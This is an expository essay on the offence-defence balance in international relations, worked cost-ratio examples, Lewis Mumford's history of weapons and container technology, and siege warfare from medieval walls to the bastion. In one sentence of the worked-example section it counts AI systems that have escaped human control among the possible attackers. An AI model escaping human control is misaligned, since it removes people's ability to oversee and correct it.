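# Attack, Defence and Containment in the History of Technology and in AI

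## What attack, defence and the balance between them mean

The offence-defence balance is a concept from international relations that compares the difficulty of attacking with the difficulty of defending. Political scientists have used it since the 1970s to explain why states arm, make alliances and go to war. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence and biotechnology have used it to ask whether new tools in those fields will do more to help people who intend harm or people who try to prevent it.

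Scholars have long disputed how technology affects the balance between attack and defence. Some hold that inventions such as cannon, railways and tanks shifted the advantage from one to the other, and that these shifts help to explain when wars broke out and which states lasted. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Others doubt that technology sets the balance at all. A practical question, which applies to pathogens and software as much as to armies, is whether it is better to defend against a danger wherever it may strike or to contain it where it arises.

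### Basic terms

An attack is an attempt to take, damage or control something against the will of the party that holds it. Defence means measures at or near the target that keep an attack from succeeding, such as a city wall, a vaccine or a repair to faulty software. Containment means measures at the source of a danger or along its path that limit who can make, hold or use it, or where it can go.

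An essay from The Course Correct, a blog with a series on the balance in AI and biotechnology, gives an example of how containment and defence differ. Small machines that make DNA to order could help somebody build a pathogen. Safety rules for the machines would be containment, while vaccines and treatments available to everyone would be defence. Such rules are hard to write and enforce, which the essay treats as a good reason to build defences, though it also warns against relying on them.

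A technology is dual-use if people can use it for both harmful and beneficial ends. A railway near a frontier, for example, can carry traders or troops. Whether a technology is dual-use is separate from whether a weapon suits attack or defence. A tank may serve for both, but it is a weapon either way. Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more states, groups or individuals. It raises the number of possible attackers, so it can increase the danger even if attacks become no cheaper.

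### Two definitions of the balance

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the best-known definition. Attack has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own, and defence has the advantage when the reverse is true. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, called Jervis's article one of the most influential on international relations of the previous 25 years, and summarised its claim that anything that makes attack easier and more effective tends to make states compete more fiercely for security.

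Jervis splits the question of whether attack or defence is "easier" into two. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with a given inventory of forces, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's blow.

The budget question matters mainly for arms races. Suppose that one dollar of defence offsets three dollars of attacking power. If one state adds $9 million of arms, its rival can restore its safety with $3 million, the first state can answer that with $1 million, and the responses keep shrinking until the race ends. Jervis describes this path to a stable equilibrium without numbers, so the figures here are only illustrative. If each dollar of attack instead took two dollars to offset, the same $9 million would lead to responses of $18 million and then $36 million,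 and they would keep growing.

In a crisis, if striking first brings a large advantage, even a government that wants peace has a reason to attack once it thinks war is likely, and it knows that its rival has the same reason. Jervis adds that if governments expect wars to be short and decisive, they arm heavily in peacetime, because the fighting will be over before their factories can supply the army. They also look for allies in advance, because they will have no time to find any later.

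By the 1990s, critics were complaining that the theory lacked an agreed definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) defined it as the ratio of the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has deployed forces worth $10 million and the attacker would need forces worth $30 million to get past them, the balance is 3:1. They thought the critics had exaggerated how hard the balance was to measure.

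Some attackers want to steal a file or start an epidemic, not take territory. The Course Correct therefore defines the ratio more generally, as the attacker's cost of carrying out an attack divided by the defender's cost of protecting its interests against it. A ratio above one favours defence, and a ratio below one favours attack. At 3:1 the attacker must spend three times as much as the defender, and at 1:6 the defender must spend six times as much as the attacker. The ratio is easy to misread because the larger number belongs to the side with the disadvantage.

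The ratio compares what the two sides must spend. It doesn't show whether striking first is an advantage or who would win. A ratio of 3:1 favours the defender, but an attacker who can afford to spend four times as much as the defender will still get through.

### The security dilemma and Jervis's four cases

Even a peaceful state should care whether attack is easy, and the usual reason given is the security dilemma, a term that the scholar John Herz coined in 1950. No higher authority protects states, so each looks after its own safety, and many measures that make one state safer make others less safe. The others then arm in response. This problem is mild within a country, where, as Jervis observes, a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours.

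Navies show the difference. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that such a fleet could only be offensive. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers this partly right, because Germany did build its navy against Britain, but he notes that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British navy.

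Written assessments of offensive and defensive advantage can also be flawed. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, and that Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum favoured building. Jervis points out that it left out the possibility that neither side would build, which biased the comparison.

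For Jervis, the strength of the dilemma depends on two variables, the balance between attack and defence and whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. He takes the essence of defence to be keeping the other side out of one's territory, so a purely defensive weapon can do this without being able to enter the enemy's land. Forts and fixed guns come close, and so does a railway gauge. Russia laid its tracks wider than its neighbours did, which hindered the attacker's supply trains whether Russia was being invaded or was invading a neighbour. Together the two variables give four cases.

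| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive arms look like defensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. A peaceful state has to arm and behave like an aggressor. | The dilemma exists but is weaker. Peaceful states can often find policies that suit them all. |
| **Offensive arms differ from defensive ones** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay. A build-up of offensive arms gives warning. | Doubly stable. A peaceful state has no reason to buy offensive arms. |

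When attack has the advantage and offensive weapons can't be told apart from defensive ones, a state that only wants to keep what it has must buy the same weapons as a conqueror, and attacking is its best protection. Arms races are likely, and crises turn into wars. Jervis finds no perfect example but thinks Europe before 1914 came close, because its leaders believed that attack had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations.

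If defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive arms look alike, neighbours remain uneasy, because the armies and mobile guns that support a fortress can also support an invasion. But when one state builds up its strength, it gains more security than any other state loses. Jervis thinks this describes most periods of history.

When attack has the advantage but offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, peace is uneasy. States can buy arms that threaten nobody, and they can wait for warning, since an aggressor must first build visibly offensive forces. But they must watch each other closely, and if attack has a large enough advantage, even a peaceful state may choose to attack first. When defence has the advantage and the weapons can also be told apart, both sources of trouble disappear.

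Jervis says that this last, safest world would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if decision makers had understood their technology. Trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, and both Germany and France could have made themselves secure behind strong lines. Europe in those years therefore fits the worst case if we go by what its leaders believed, and the best case if we go by their weapons. Anyone who uses the balance to explain how governments behave has to say whether they mean the balance leaders believed in or the one their weapons created.

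No defence can reliably stop nuclear weapons, but a state that strikes with them can expect destruction in return. Jervis argues that the result is much the same as if defence had the advantage, in that security is fairly easy to achieve and neither side gains by striking first. A shield over a state's own cities therefore counts as offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation can try to change the status quo by force. Submarine missiles count as defensive if they are too inaccurate to hit the enemy's missiles, since they are then useful mainly for retaliating against cities.

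### A worked example

So far we have treated the balance as a single number, with one side as the attacker. When either of two rivals might attack, there are two balances, one for each possible attacker. The Course Correct works through an example with two invented countries, which we call A and B.

A wants half of B's territory. B is mountainous, so A would have to spend three times as much on the attack as B on stopping it. That balance is 3:1 and favours defence. B, for its part, wants half of A's territory. A lies open and B has built its forces for attack, so A would have to spend six times as much on stopping B as B on attacking. That balance is 1:6 and favours attack. The compound balance, a measure that the essay takes from Glaser and Kaufmann, is the product of the two:

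3/1 × 1/6 = 3/6 = 1/2, or 1:2

If the product of the two balances is below one, the pair as a whole favours attack. For example, for each unit that B spends, A might have to spend three to attack B and six to defend itself against B. Each side then does relatively better as the attacker, because A's disadvantage is half as large when it attacks as when it defends, and B's advantage is twice as large. Both may therefore prefer to strike first, even though the balance favours defence when A attacks B.

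Now change one figure. A builds fortifications along the border until stopping B costs it no more than attacking costs B. The balance with B as attacker moves from 1:6 to 1:1, and the other stays where it was:

3/1 × 1/1 = 3, or 3:1

A must now spend three units on attack for every unit B spends on defence, but only one unit on defence for every unit B spends on attack. B has kept its threefold advantage in defence and lost its advantage in attack, so each side now does relatively better when defending. If A's defence had improved only to 1:4, the product of the two ratios would have been 3:4, which is below one. The product reaches one at 1:3, when A has halved its cost of defence.

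The multiplication uses relative costs, and this limits what follows from it. Rearranging the terms makes the limit visible:

(A's attack ÷ B's defence) × (B's attack ÷ A's defence) = (A's attack ÷ A's defence) × (B's attack ÷ B's defence)

On the right, each side's cost of attack is divided by its own cost of defence. The product of these two fractions can be below one even when only one of them is. Suppose that attack costs A $3 billion and defence costs it $12 billion, while attack costs B $2 billion and defence $1 billion. The balances are still 3:1 and 1:6, and the product is still 1:2. But B would pay twice as much to attack as to defend, so it would not attack if money were all that counted. A product below one therefore makes it possible, but not certain, that both sides prefer to attack.

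The calculation also leaves out how much either side wants the other's land, how many people a war would kill, and whether the loser could retaliate. It does not show whether forces already in the field gain anything by moving first, which was Jervis's second question and matters most in a crisis. It also treats attack and defence as separate purchases, although the same division may be able to do either.

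A single balance is enough for some dangers, such as a lone terrorist with a pathogen, because the public will not attack first. The Course Correct says the compound balance is needed for rival states, well-resourced terrorist groups and AI systems that have escaped human control. A side that thinks of itself as the defender against any of these might see a reason to act first.

### Why a weapon has no balance of its own

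Each number in the example depended on who was fighting whom, for what and where, even if A's tanks and aircraft stayed the same. If A wanted all of B's territory, B's small population might be too thinly spread to hold it, and the balance could fall from 3:1 to 1:1. If A attacked a third country, C, with a long exposed coast, the balance might be 1:2. A change that seems to help defence can also provoke a larger attack. If B makes only half its land harder to take, A may decide to try to take all of it.

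Jervis explains that terrain matters because a defender usually fires from cover while the attacker crosses open ground. Anything that lengthens the crossing, slows it or exposes the attacker on the way helps the defender. The Washington naval agreements of 1922 relied on distance in this way. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, though it refused to include Hawaii. A Japanese fleet of that size could not expect to win far from home. The American fleet, without strong bases on the way, would have had to cross an ocean while Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines wore it down. The ships could be used for attack or defence, but the width of the Pacific did much to make them more useful for defence.

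Between the world wars, diplomats tried hard to sort weapons into offensive and defensive kinds. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks, thought this was hopeless because the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could still see that some weapons were clearly of one kind, even without a precise dividing line. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon, but his own examples show how much a weapon's role depends on the situation. Tanks led the German breakthrough in the Ardennes in 1940, and a well-placed French reserve of tanks would have been the best way to cut it off. Anti-aircraft missiles work only against an enemy that flies over them, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover its advancing troops. Even immobile forts made German expansion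 easier. In 1936 the German foreign minister explained that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not come to their aid and would reconsider their foreign policies.

Comparing prices alone is misleading in the same way, because it leaves out how many missiles miss, how many crews die before they can fire, and what else the attacker brings. At the time of the 1973 war, an anti-tank missile cost about $20,000 and a tank about $500,000, so a defender could buy 25 missiles for the price of one tank. The war at first seemed to show that cheap missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but later studies of the fighting cast doubt on that conclusion, and Jervis declined to give a firm judgement.

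Cogan and Panda face the same difficulty in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, which asks what drones would do for Taiwan in a conflict with China. They use four indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, how near each side comes to its best strategy, and how it uses its forces. They argue that drones can help Taiwan by raising an attacker's losses and complicating its supply, but only if procurement is cheap, production can survive disruption and military doctrine changes. This finding concerns an island facing one opponent and would not carry over to two neighbours with a flat land border between them.

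The Course Correct reports that many people in biosecurity call biology "offence-dominant". The same caution applies here, because the phrase doesn't specify an attacker, a defender or an aim. Even with the same pathogen, a group that wants to kill at random faces different difficulties from a government that wants to disable an enemy's army without infecting its own citizens.

A change in the balance between two sides can also shift the balance with a third. Suppose C has a secret stock of highly contagious germs but has never used them against A for fear that the disease would come back across the border. A now builds its fortifications along its border with C as well as with B. If they stop people from crossing, they also protect C from its own weapon. The fortifications that moved the compound balance between A and B to 3:1 have made a biological attack on A less risky for C. The Course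 Correct imagines a compound balance of 1:50 between A and C, and combines the two balances by a geometric mean, √(3 × 0.02), which is about 0.24, or roughly 1:4. By that measure, attack has the advantage overall. The essay leaves open whether a mean is the right way to combine them. One could instead weight each conflict by the harm it would do, or look only at the most dangerous pair, which would put the figure at 1:50.

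## Mumford on weapons, war and containers

Some forty years before Jervis set out his theory of the balance, the American writer Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) treated guns, walls and granaries as parts of a single history of technology. According to Halton's *A Brief Biography of Lewis Mumford (1895-1990)*, tuberculosis forced him to leave City College in New York without a degree, and he preferred to call himself a writer, not a scholar or a historian. He was architecture critic of *The New Yorker* for over thirty years. By 1938 he was urging the United States to enter the coming war, in which his son Geddes was killed in 1944. He criticised nuclear weapons in 1946 and American involvement in Vietnam in 1965. Lybeck notes in *The critical theory of Lewis Mumford* that Mumford is often credited with founding the history of technology as a discipline, although he was highly critical of technology.

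Three of Mumford's claims matter for attack and defence. He held that war did much to mechanise European life. He also held that siege cannon took away the advantage of walled towns, and that efforts to regain it remade those towns. Finally, he thought historians overrate tools and weapons and overlook container technology, the things people use to hold, store and carry. Each claim needs its own evidence, since factories could have adopted army methods of organising work even if no cannon had ever breached a wall.

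### How armies spread the machine

In *Technics and Civilization*, Mumford (1934) used "the machine" as shorthand for the whole complex of devices, skills and habits behind modern industry. He argued that this complex had been growing in western Europe for at least seven centuries before the industrial revolution. People had to get used to regular, ordered work before complicated machines were much use to them. He found that order in the monastery, the army and the counting-house before it reached the factory.

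Mumford makes his case about war in the second chapter, "Agents of Mechanization", which begins with mining. He saw the mine as the first workplace cut off from daylight and the seasons. Deep mines needed expensive pumps and hoists, which brought in investors, and armies' demand for metal for guns kept the mines busy. The chapter then moves from hunting animals to hunting people, and from there to the army.

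Casting cannon required large furnaces and a lot of fuel. Mumford also pointed out that a gun is mechanically a one-cylinder engine, in which the explosion drives out a ball rather than the piston of later engines. Drill made soldiers something like standard parts, because officers trained them to load and fire in fixed steps, on command, until any man could take another's place.

Governments also wanted weapons with identical parts. A gunsmith working by hand has to fit each new part to its own musket, but if the parts are identical, a soldier can repair a broken gun with a piece from any other. French and American makers were working on such muskets for their governments by the end of the eighteenth century. Armies also bought in bulk. Louis XIV had to put some 100,000 soldiers into uniform. Mumford called an army the ideal consumer because it makes nothing and war soon destroys what it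 buys.

Mumford concluded that at every stage of the machine's modern development, war, more than industry or trade, "showed in complete outline the main features that characterize the machine". Stevenson and Liu, who quote the line in a student paper on the book, thought it still held. Their example is the internet, which began at ARPA, a research agency of the American defence department, because the department wanted to keep control of its information in wartime.

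Mumford's thesis is narrower than "war drives invention", which is how people often shorten it. He credits armies with bringing standard parts, trained hands and bulk orders together in one organisation, but leaves open who invented the parts. His own evidence counts against the shorter version. Stevenson and Liu report that his "primary inventions" of the period before 1750 were the mechanical clock, the telescope, cheap paper, print, the printing press, the magnetic compass and the scientific method, none of which is a weapon. He wrote that in the later age of electricity, the vineyard, the farm and the physiological laboratory had guided many of the most fruitful investigations. Elsewhere in the book, he also gives up part of his argument about standard goods by calling the printed sheet the first completely standardised product, earlier than the military uniform.

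In *War and Human Progress* (1950), the economic historian John Nef disputed the thesis, arguing that war had held industry back more than it had helped. English coal mining and other heavy industries grew quickly in the century after 1540, when England was more peaceful than most of the Continent. A defender of Mumford can reply that a peaceful industry may still copy its methods of organisation from armies, which keeps the point about drill and discipline but concedes that industry did not need war to grow.

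Mumford's account of war and the machine, even if entirely right, would not show that attack gained an advantage over defence. If army contracts halve the price of every weapon, attacker and defender both pay half as much, and a 3:1 balance between them does not change.

### Cannon and the walled town

Mumford's argument about cannon concerns the balance between attack and defence. He made it in *The Culture of Cities* (1938), in a section called "War as City-Builder", and returned to it in *The City in History* (1961) under the same section title.

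In Mumford's account, defence was stronger than attack before cannon. A plain masonry wall manned by townspeople was enough to stop most attackers, and a town that outgrew its wall could build another further out. The artillery of the late fifteenth century made such towns vulnerable. They had to hire soldiers who could march out and fight in the open, and in the sixteenth century they adopted the deep, angular fortifications that Italian engineers had designed to withstand guns and to carry them.

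Mumford was more interested in how the new fortifications changed life inside the town than in who won the sieges. They took up so much land and money that a town could not easily move them outwards. As the population grew, people built upwards and filled in the gardens, and land prices rose. The hired soldiers needed barracks, arsenals and drill grounds, and Mumford compared the place of the barracks in the baroque city with that of the monastery in the medieval one. The expense also helped princes against independent towns, since a ruler who taxed a whole territory could pay for more guns and engineers.

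Mumford gives no figures for the balance between attack and defence, but invented ones can illustrate his point. Suppose a town spends 2 units on a wall, and an attacker without cannon must spend 6 to get through it. The ratio of the attacker's spending to the town's is 3:1. Cannon cut the attacker's cost to 2, and the ratio falls to 1:1. The town then spends 6 on new fortifications, which raise the attacker's cost to 12. The ratio is now 2:1, so defence has regained much of its advantage, but the town is spending three times as much as before. Mumford cared most about this extra burden, which the ratio does not show.

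Mumford treats cannon mainly as a weapon for besiegers, but towns had cannon for decades before the date at which he says cannon undid their defences. *Towns and Defence in Later Medieval Germany* describes even small towns as having large numbers of cannon, and the means to make more, by the early fifteenth century. Brunswick was making its own gunpowder in 1430, and Strassburg let its gunfounder take outside work only after he had finished the city's orders. Mumford could answer that the later guns were better and that a prince could bring more of them to one place. In that case the advantage came more from the quality and number of the guns, and the money to pay for them, than from the invention of cannon.

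Mumford's argument about crowding also needs correcting, because early modern towns nearly always took in more land and rearranged their streets when they modernised their fortifications. A town could still fill up afterwards, confined by its expensive new works, so he may be right about the years between one rebuilding and the next. He seems to have understated the influence of military engineers, who shaped street grids, parade squares and ring roads as well as barracks. Many of these outlasted the walls.

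### The neglected container

The first chapter of *Technics and Civilization* opens by sorting technology into kinds. Besides tools and machines, Mumford listed utensils, such as baskets and pots; apparatus, such as dye vats and brick kilns; and utilities, such as reservoirs, aqueducts, roads and buildings. He counted railway tracks and electric transmission lines as modern utilities. He thought people overlook utensils, apparatus and utilities, although everything else depends on them, because noisy, moving things draw more attention than things that stand still.

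By 1961 Mumford had made this into a claim about prehistory. The opening chapter of *The City in History*, "Sanctuary, Village and Stronghold", describes the Neolithic, when people took up farming and settled in villages, as above all an age of containers. He counted jars, cisterns, barns, granaries, houses, irrigation ditches and the village itself as containers. A jar with a lid kept rats and insects out of the grain. Bins and cisterns stored food and water from one season to the next, so a family could stay in one place through the winter. Mumford complained that modern scholars missed this because they measured technical progress by machines.

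Mumford repeated the complaint in the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine*. Because the need for tools is so obvious, he wrote, it is easy to make too much of the stone tools of hundreds of thousands of years ago, long before they became specialised and efficient. Biologists and anthropologists had overlooked many other activities, and in many of these other species long knew more than people did. He thought that identifying technology with tools and machines mistook the part for the whole. The neglect was never complete, since on the same page he names three scholars, R. U. Sayce, Daryll Forde and André Leroi-Gourhan, who had already put forward evidence on his side.

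Mumford was well aware that a container isn't necessarily peaceful. For most of its history, he wrote, the city had been "a container of organised violence and a transmitter of war". In *The City*, a review of *The City in History*, Marris identifies this as a recurring theme and describes the book as a long, loose survey by a writer with the manner of an Old Testament prophet.

Mumford (1967), in *The Myth of the Machine*, traced the connection between war and containers to grain. In early Sumer and Egypt, officials stored the surplus in central granaries inside a fortified citadel. Whoever collected and handed it out could control a large population, as long as "walls and warriors" constantly guarded the granary. Writing began as a way to count the grain coming in and going out. According to a later chronicle, 5,400 soldiers ate each day in the presence of Sargon of Akkad. Mumford placed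 them inside the citadel, where they protected the treasure and the temple granary.

A full granary therefore helps defenders sit out a siege, which makes an attack harder, but it also gives the attacker a much better reason to come. A village that lives from day to day has little to steal, but once it stores a year's food in a single building, it has to defend that building.

Kings also organised labour on a scale that no village could match. Mumford called the result the megamachine, a machine made of thousands of people who each did a small task on command. It built temples, canals and city walls. The same kind of organisation gave kings armies that could break down massive walls, wreck dams and raze cities. Mumford described organised work and organised destruction as the two poles of civilisation, served by roughly the same forces and methods. In 1934 he had treated the army as the model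 for industry, but in this later account the great public works make large-scale war possible, and both depend on the king's claim to divine authority. Mumford doubted that people would have made such an effort for any purely practical purpose. Halton quotes a 1972 passage in which Mumford calls his books of the 1960s and 1970 his most mature reading of the evidence, so the later account is more likely to be his settled view.

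Archaeological evidence gives the claim about containers some support but also raises problems for it. The oldest known stone tools in Africa are about 3.3 million years old, while the oldest known dwellings there are no more than 20,000 years old. Stone blades last longer than skin bags, so a history based on surviving objects will favour tools. But some of the gap may be real. The Hadza of Tanzania and the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, who hunt and gather, keep food for a few days at most and have no storage pits or bins. People in colder regions have more reason to store food, and the evidence for dwellings in Europe and Asia goes back much further than in Africa. Where storage was important, people could develop it before farming, contrary to what Mumford's picture of a Neolithic age of containers might suggest.

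Mumford's claim is most doubtful where it concerns men and women. He associated tools and weapons with men, who went out and attacked the world, and utensils with women, who stayed near home and protected what was there. Swer (2004), in *Technics and (para)praxis*, argues that Freud's ideas were fundamental to Mumford's views on mind, culture and history, and through them to his view of technology. That may help to explain why he read so much into the shapes of things. Actual households vary more than this. Marakwet women in Kenya control the granaries, and the men depend on the women's labour. Among the Mpondo of South Africa, women look after the stores near the house, but men control the grain pits beside the cattle enclosure, where women may not go.

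### Whether Mumford thought that technology favours attack

Mumford does not claim in any of these arguments that technology in general favours attack. Readers who attribute that view to him are inferring it, probably from his thesis about war and machinery combined with his account of cannon, but the two together do not support it. Armies can spread mechanical methods that help attackers and defenders equally, and his account of cannon covers one kind of weapon and one kind of target for about a century, after which the towns rebuilt their defences.

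Mumford's later work gives some reason to resist the inference. In 1967 he wrote that the megamachine's one lasting contribution was the myth that such a machine was absolutely irresistible. He regarded this myth as a kind of spell that held both the rulers and the people they ruled. The belief that every new weapon must get through is close to the one he was attacking.

But neglecting containers can also make attack seem stronger than it was. City walls, cisterns and granaries all help a place hold out. If historians write mainly about swords and guns, their readers will learn about the techniques that make attack easier and miss many of those that make it harder. Mumford does not draw this conclusion. It depends on how much historians have neglected containers, and military historians have hardly ignored walls. The argument is stronger for stored food and water, which determine how long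 the people behind a wall can last.

### Le Guin's bag and Sofia's jug

After Mumford, the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin took up the argument about containers in a short 1986 essay, "The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction". It starts from Elizabeth Fisher's suggestion that the first human cultural device was probably a container for gathered food. Le Guin observed that early people got most of their food by gathering, but that hunting with spears made a more exciting story than picking wild oats. Angerer, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Containment*, describe the essay as rethinking both the history of technology and the writing of science fiction around bags instead of weapons.

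Mumford says pots go unnoticed because they stand still. Le Guin adds a reason he had not stressed, that nobody can make a hero out of a bag. Her essay is mostly about how to write novels, and it offers little evidence about prehistory beyond what she took from others.

Zoë Sofia (the pen name of Zoë Sofoulis) built on Mumford in her essay "Container Technologies" (2000), published in *Hypatia*, a journal of feminist philosophy. She agreed with him that histories of technology overlook containers and that people associate containers with women, but she wanted a better explanation. One reason she gave is that philosophers since the Greeks have tended to treat space as a passive vessel in which other things act. Another is that people design utensils and utilities, such as water pipes, to be unobtrusive, so nobody has to think about them when they work well.

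Sofia also disputed Mumford's distinction between moving tools and static containers. Looking around her own home, she found that an ordinary kitchen is full of things that are a little of both. *A part of the world's worlding*, a friend's detailed commentary on the essay, also recounts her example of a house by the designer Frances Gabe, in which cupboards wash the clothes and dishes stored in them. For Sofia, containing something is itself a form of action. She borrowed an example from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, for whom a jug takes in what somebody pours, keeps it, and gives it out again.

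This makes supply part of what a container does. Heidegger's account of a craftsman making a silver chalice started with the materials already in the workshop. Sofia pointed out that somebody first had to mine, carry, store and trade the ore, and that in antiquity slaves did much of the mining. An army's victory similarly depends on wagons, barrels and depots that are easily overlooked. Modern storage is also less static than Mumford's granary. According to the commentary, "just in time" firms treat warehouse stock as waste and keep their goods moving, so they have very little in reserve when a pandemic disrupts the schedule.

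Sofia's correction makes her own thesis harder to defend. If most objects are partly tools and partly containers, it is hard to show that historians have favoured tools and neglected containers. Mumford's utilities include aqueducts, roads and railway tracks, and many books have been written about those. The complaint is more convincing if it is limited to household and storage equipment, such as baskets, jars and bins, which women used for much of their traditional work.

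### Keeping something safe and keeping something in

Nearly all the containers discussed so far hold things that people want to keep. A granary protects grain from outside dangers such as rats, damp and thieves. A quarantine station is built in much the same way, with walls and a guarded door, but the danger is inside and the walls protect everyone else. Containment, as a way of dealing with dangerous things, serves this second purpose.

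One structure can do both jobs. The Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine held back one of the largest reservoirs in Europe. When it was destroyed in June 2023, the flood forced thousands of people from their homes and ruined cropland, and the region lost its stored water.

*Containment* grew out of a 2021 workshop on "container technologies". Its editors say they changed the title because radiation, greenhouse gases and microplastics have made it hard to think about any container without thinking about how it might fail. Angerer and colleagues divide containment into holding, filtering and leaking. A filter lets some things through and stops others, like a fence with a gate. A leak may be deliberate, as in drip irrigation, or it may be a normal part of a system that its operators say is sealed.

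Their example is a study by Ignace Schoot and Charles Mather of salmon farming, where the rules did not keep farmed fish from escaping into wild rivers. Schoot and Mather observe that many regulations for such systems tolerate some leakage. How much is acceptable depends on what is inside. If a farmer loses one sack of grain in a hundred, the lost sack does no further harm. If one salmon in a hundred escapes, it can compete or breed with the wild ones, and its offspring will still be in the river after the farm mends the net.

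## Walls, cannon and the size of states

A city wall is a form of containment that keeps people out. Jericho had a stone wall 3.6 metres high in about 8000 BC. For most of the time since then, defenders behind a good wall had the advantage. In the fifteenth century, European gunners learned to knock such walls down. By about 1525, Italian engineers had designed lower, thicker walls that guns could not easily break. Because both sides recorded dates, costs and numbers of troops, sieges are the best-documented case of the balance shifting from defence to attack and back. Many historians argue that these changes made European states larger and more centralised.

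### Why high walls worked

In *Collections*, a series of essays on his history blog, Devereaux describes three ways past a wall: over it, under it or through it. Each was slow or dangerous. Men on ladders could hardly protect themselves, so ladders alone seldom worked against a prepared defence. A tunnel had to start perhaps 100 metres away and run below the foundations before the miners could collapse it and bring down the wall. A ram could break masonry, but its crew had to keep hitting the same spot while defenders shot at them from above. A besieger therefore needed a large army, plenty of time or both.

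Medieval builders in Europe worried most about attackers climbing the walls, so they generally used their stone for height rather than thickness. The stone in a wall 5 metres high and 3 metres thick could instead make one 10 metres high and 1.5 metres thick. The old walls of Siena in Tuscany stood 6 to 10 metres high but were only 1 to 1.5 metres thick, according to Pessina's study of the city's military archives, *L'organizzazione militare della repubblica di Siena, 1524-1555* (2022).

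Catapults did little to change this. Warwolf, thought to be the largest trebuchet (a catapult with a long throwing arm), hurled stones of nearly 300 pounds and opened breaches at Stirling Castle in 1304. But most catapults only smashed battlements and towers so that troops could climb more safely, and builders responded by making walls about half a metre thicker. The political economists Mangini and Petroff note in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* (2022) that most of the cities that changed hands in this period fell to revolts inside the walls rather than to foreign armies.

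### The siege gun

The first certain description of a European cannon is in a Florentine document of 1326. Early guns were hard to move by land and sometimes burst, and masons had to chisel stone balls to fit them. McGaha's *Cannon and Fortresses in Early Modern Europe* lists the improvements that made guns dangerous to walls. From the 1420s, makers formed gunpowder into larger grains, which made it more resistant to damp and about 30 per cent more powerful. Founders cast stronger barrels, and iron balls replaced stone ones. An iron ball weighs roughly three times as much as a stone ball of the same size, so a smaller gun could hit as hard as a much larger one had before.

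Size had been the main obstacle, because a gun that had to travel by water could threaten only towns that boats could reach. By the end of the century, French guns travelled on wheeled carriages and had trunnions, pegs on either side of the barrel that let the crew tilt it up or down without moving the carriage.

Charles VIII of France took about forty siege guns and 18,000 men into Italy in 1494 to claim the throne of Naples. He reached the fortress of Mordano on 19 October, and the next day his troops entered through a breach and massacred the inhabitants. People might have expected the fortress to hold out for weeks or months. The historian Francesco Guicciardini wrote that the French guns did as much damage in a few hours as Italian sieges had once done in the same number of days. Florence soon surrendered, and so did Naples in 1495.

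The campaign showed that mobile guns could breach an old fortress in a day, but Charles owed much of his success to places that surrendered without a siege. Several states then formed a league against him and fought him to a bloody draw at Fornovo in July 1495, and the French never kept what they won in Italy.

Thickness also mattered. By the time the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took Constantinople in 1453, his gunners had fired some 5,000 shots with 55,000 pounds of powder. The inner wall was a thousand years old and up to 6 metres thick, and Devereaux notes in a later essay of the series that it still withstood the guns in many places.

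### How the bastion restored the defence

Italian engineers began by patching old fortresses and piling earth behind their walls. Because earth absorbs cannonballs that would shatter masonry, they then built thick banks of earth faced with stone or brick. These banks needed a wide base, so the same labour produced a lower wall than before. The new walls also leaned back slightly. Both changes made them easier to climb, so defenders had to shoot attackers before they reached the top.

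A soldier on top of a straight wall can't shoot someone at its foot without leaning out. If he stands in a tower that projects from the wall, he can shoot sideways along it, but a round or square tower leaves a patch of ground in front of itself that no defender can see. A bastion removes this blind spot. It is a broad gun platform, shaped like an arrowhead, that juts out from the wall. Its two short sides, the flanks, meet the wall at right angles, and guns there fire straight along it. Its two long sides, the faces, run outward to a point. Guns on the flanks of the neighbouring bastions can fire along these faces, so an attacker has nowhere to shelter.

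Fire from the side is also more destructive, because a ball shot along the wall may hit several climbers, while one shot outward crosses their line only once. The slanting faces gave some protection too. A ball that strikes square on delivers all its momentum into the wall, but one that strikes at 30 degrees to the surface delivers only half and may glance off.

Engineers had to get the angles and distances right. At Siena, the wall between two of the new bastions curved inward, so their guns could not cover each other and parts of the wall had no protection. The government had to add a two-storey gun position between them.

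A wide ditch in front made the wall effectively higher again and hid its base from enemy guns. Beyond the main wall, engineers added triangular outworks called ravelins. These were open at the back, so attackers who captured one had no cover from the defenders on the main wall.

Besiegers now had to dig. They surrounded the town with two lines of earthworks, one facing inward and one facing outward against any army that came to help the town. Then, mostly at night, they dug trenches towards the walls until they could place guns close enough to breach them. Both sides could estimate how many metres a day the diggers would advance and how long the food would last, so many garrisons surrendered on terms before the final assault. If a garrison held out to the end and lost, the victors commonly sacked the town for about three days.

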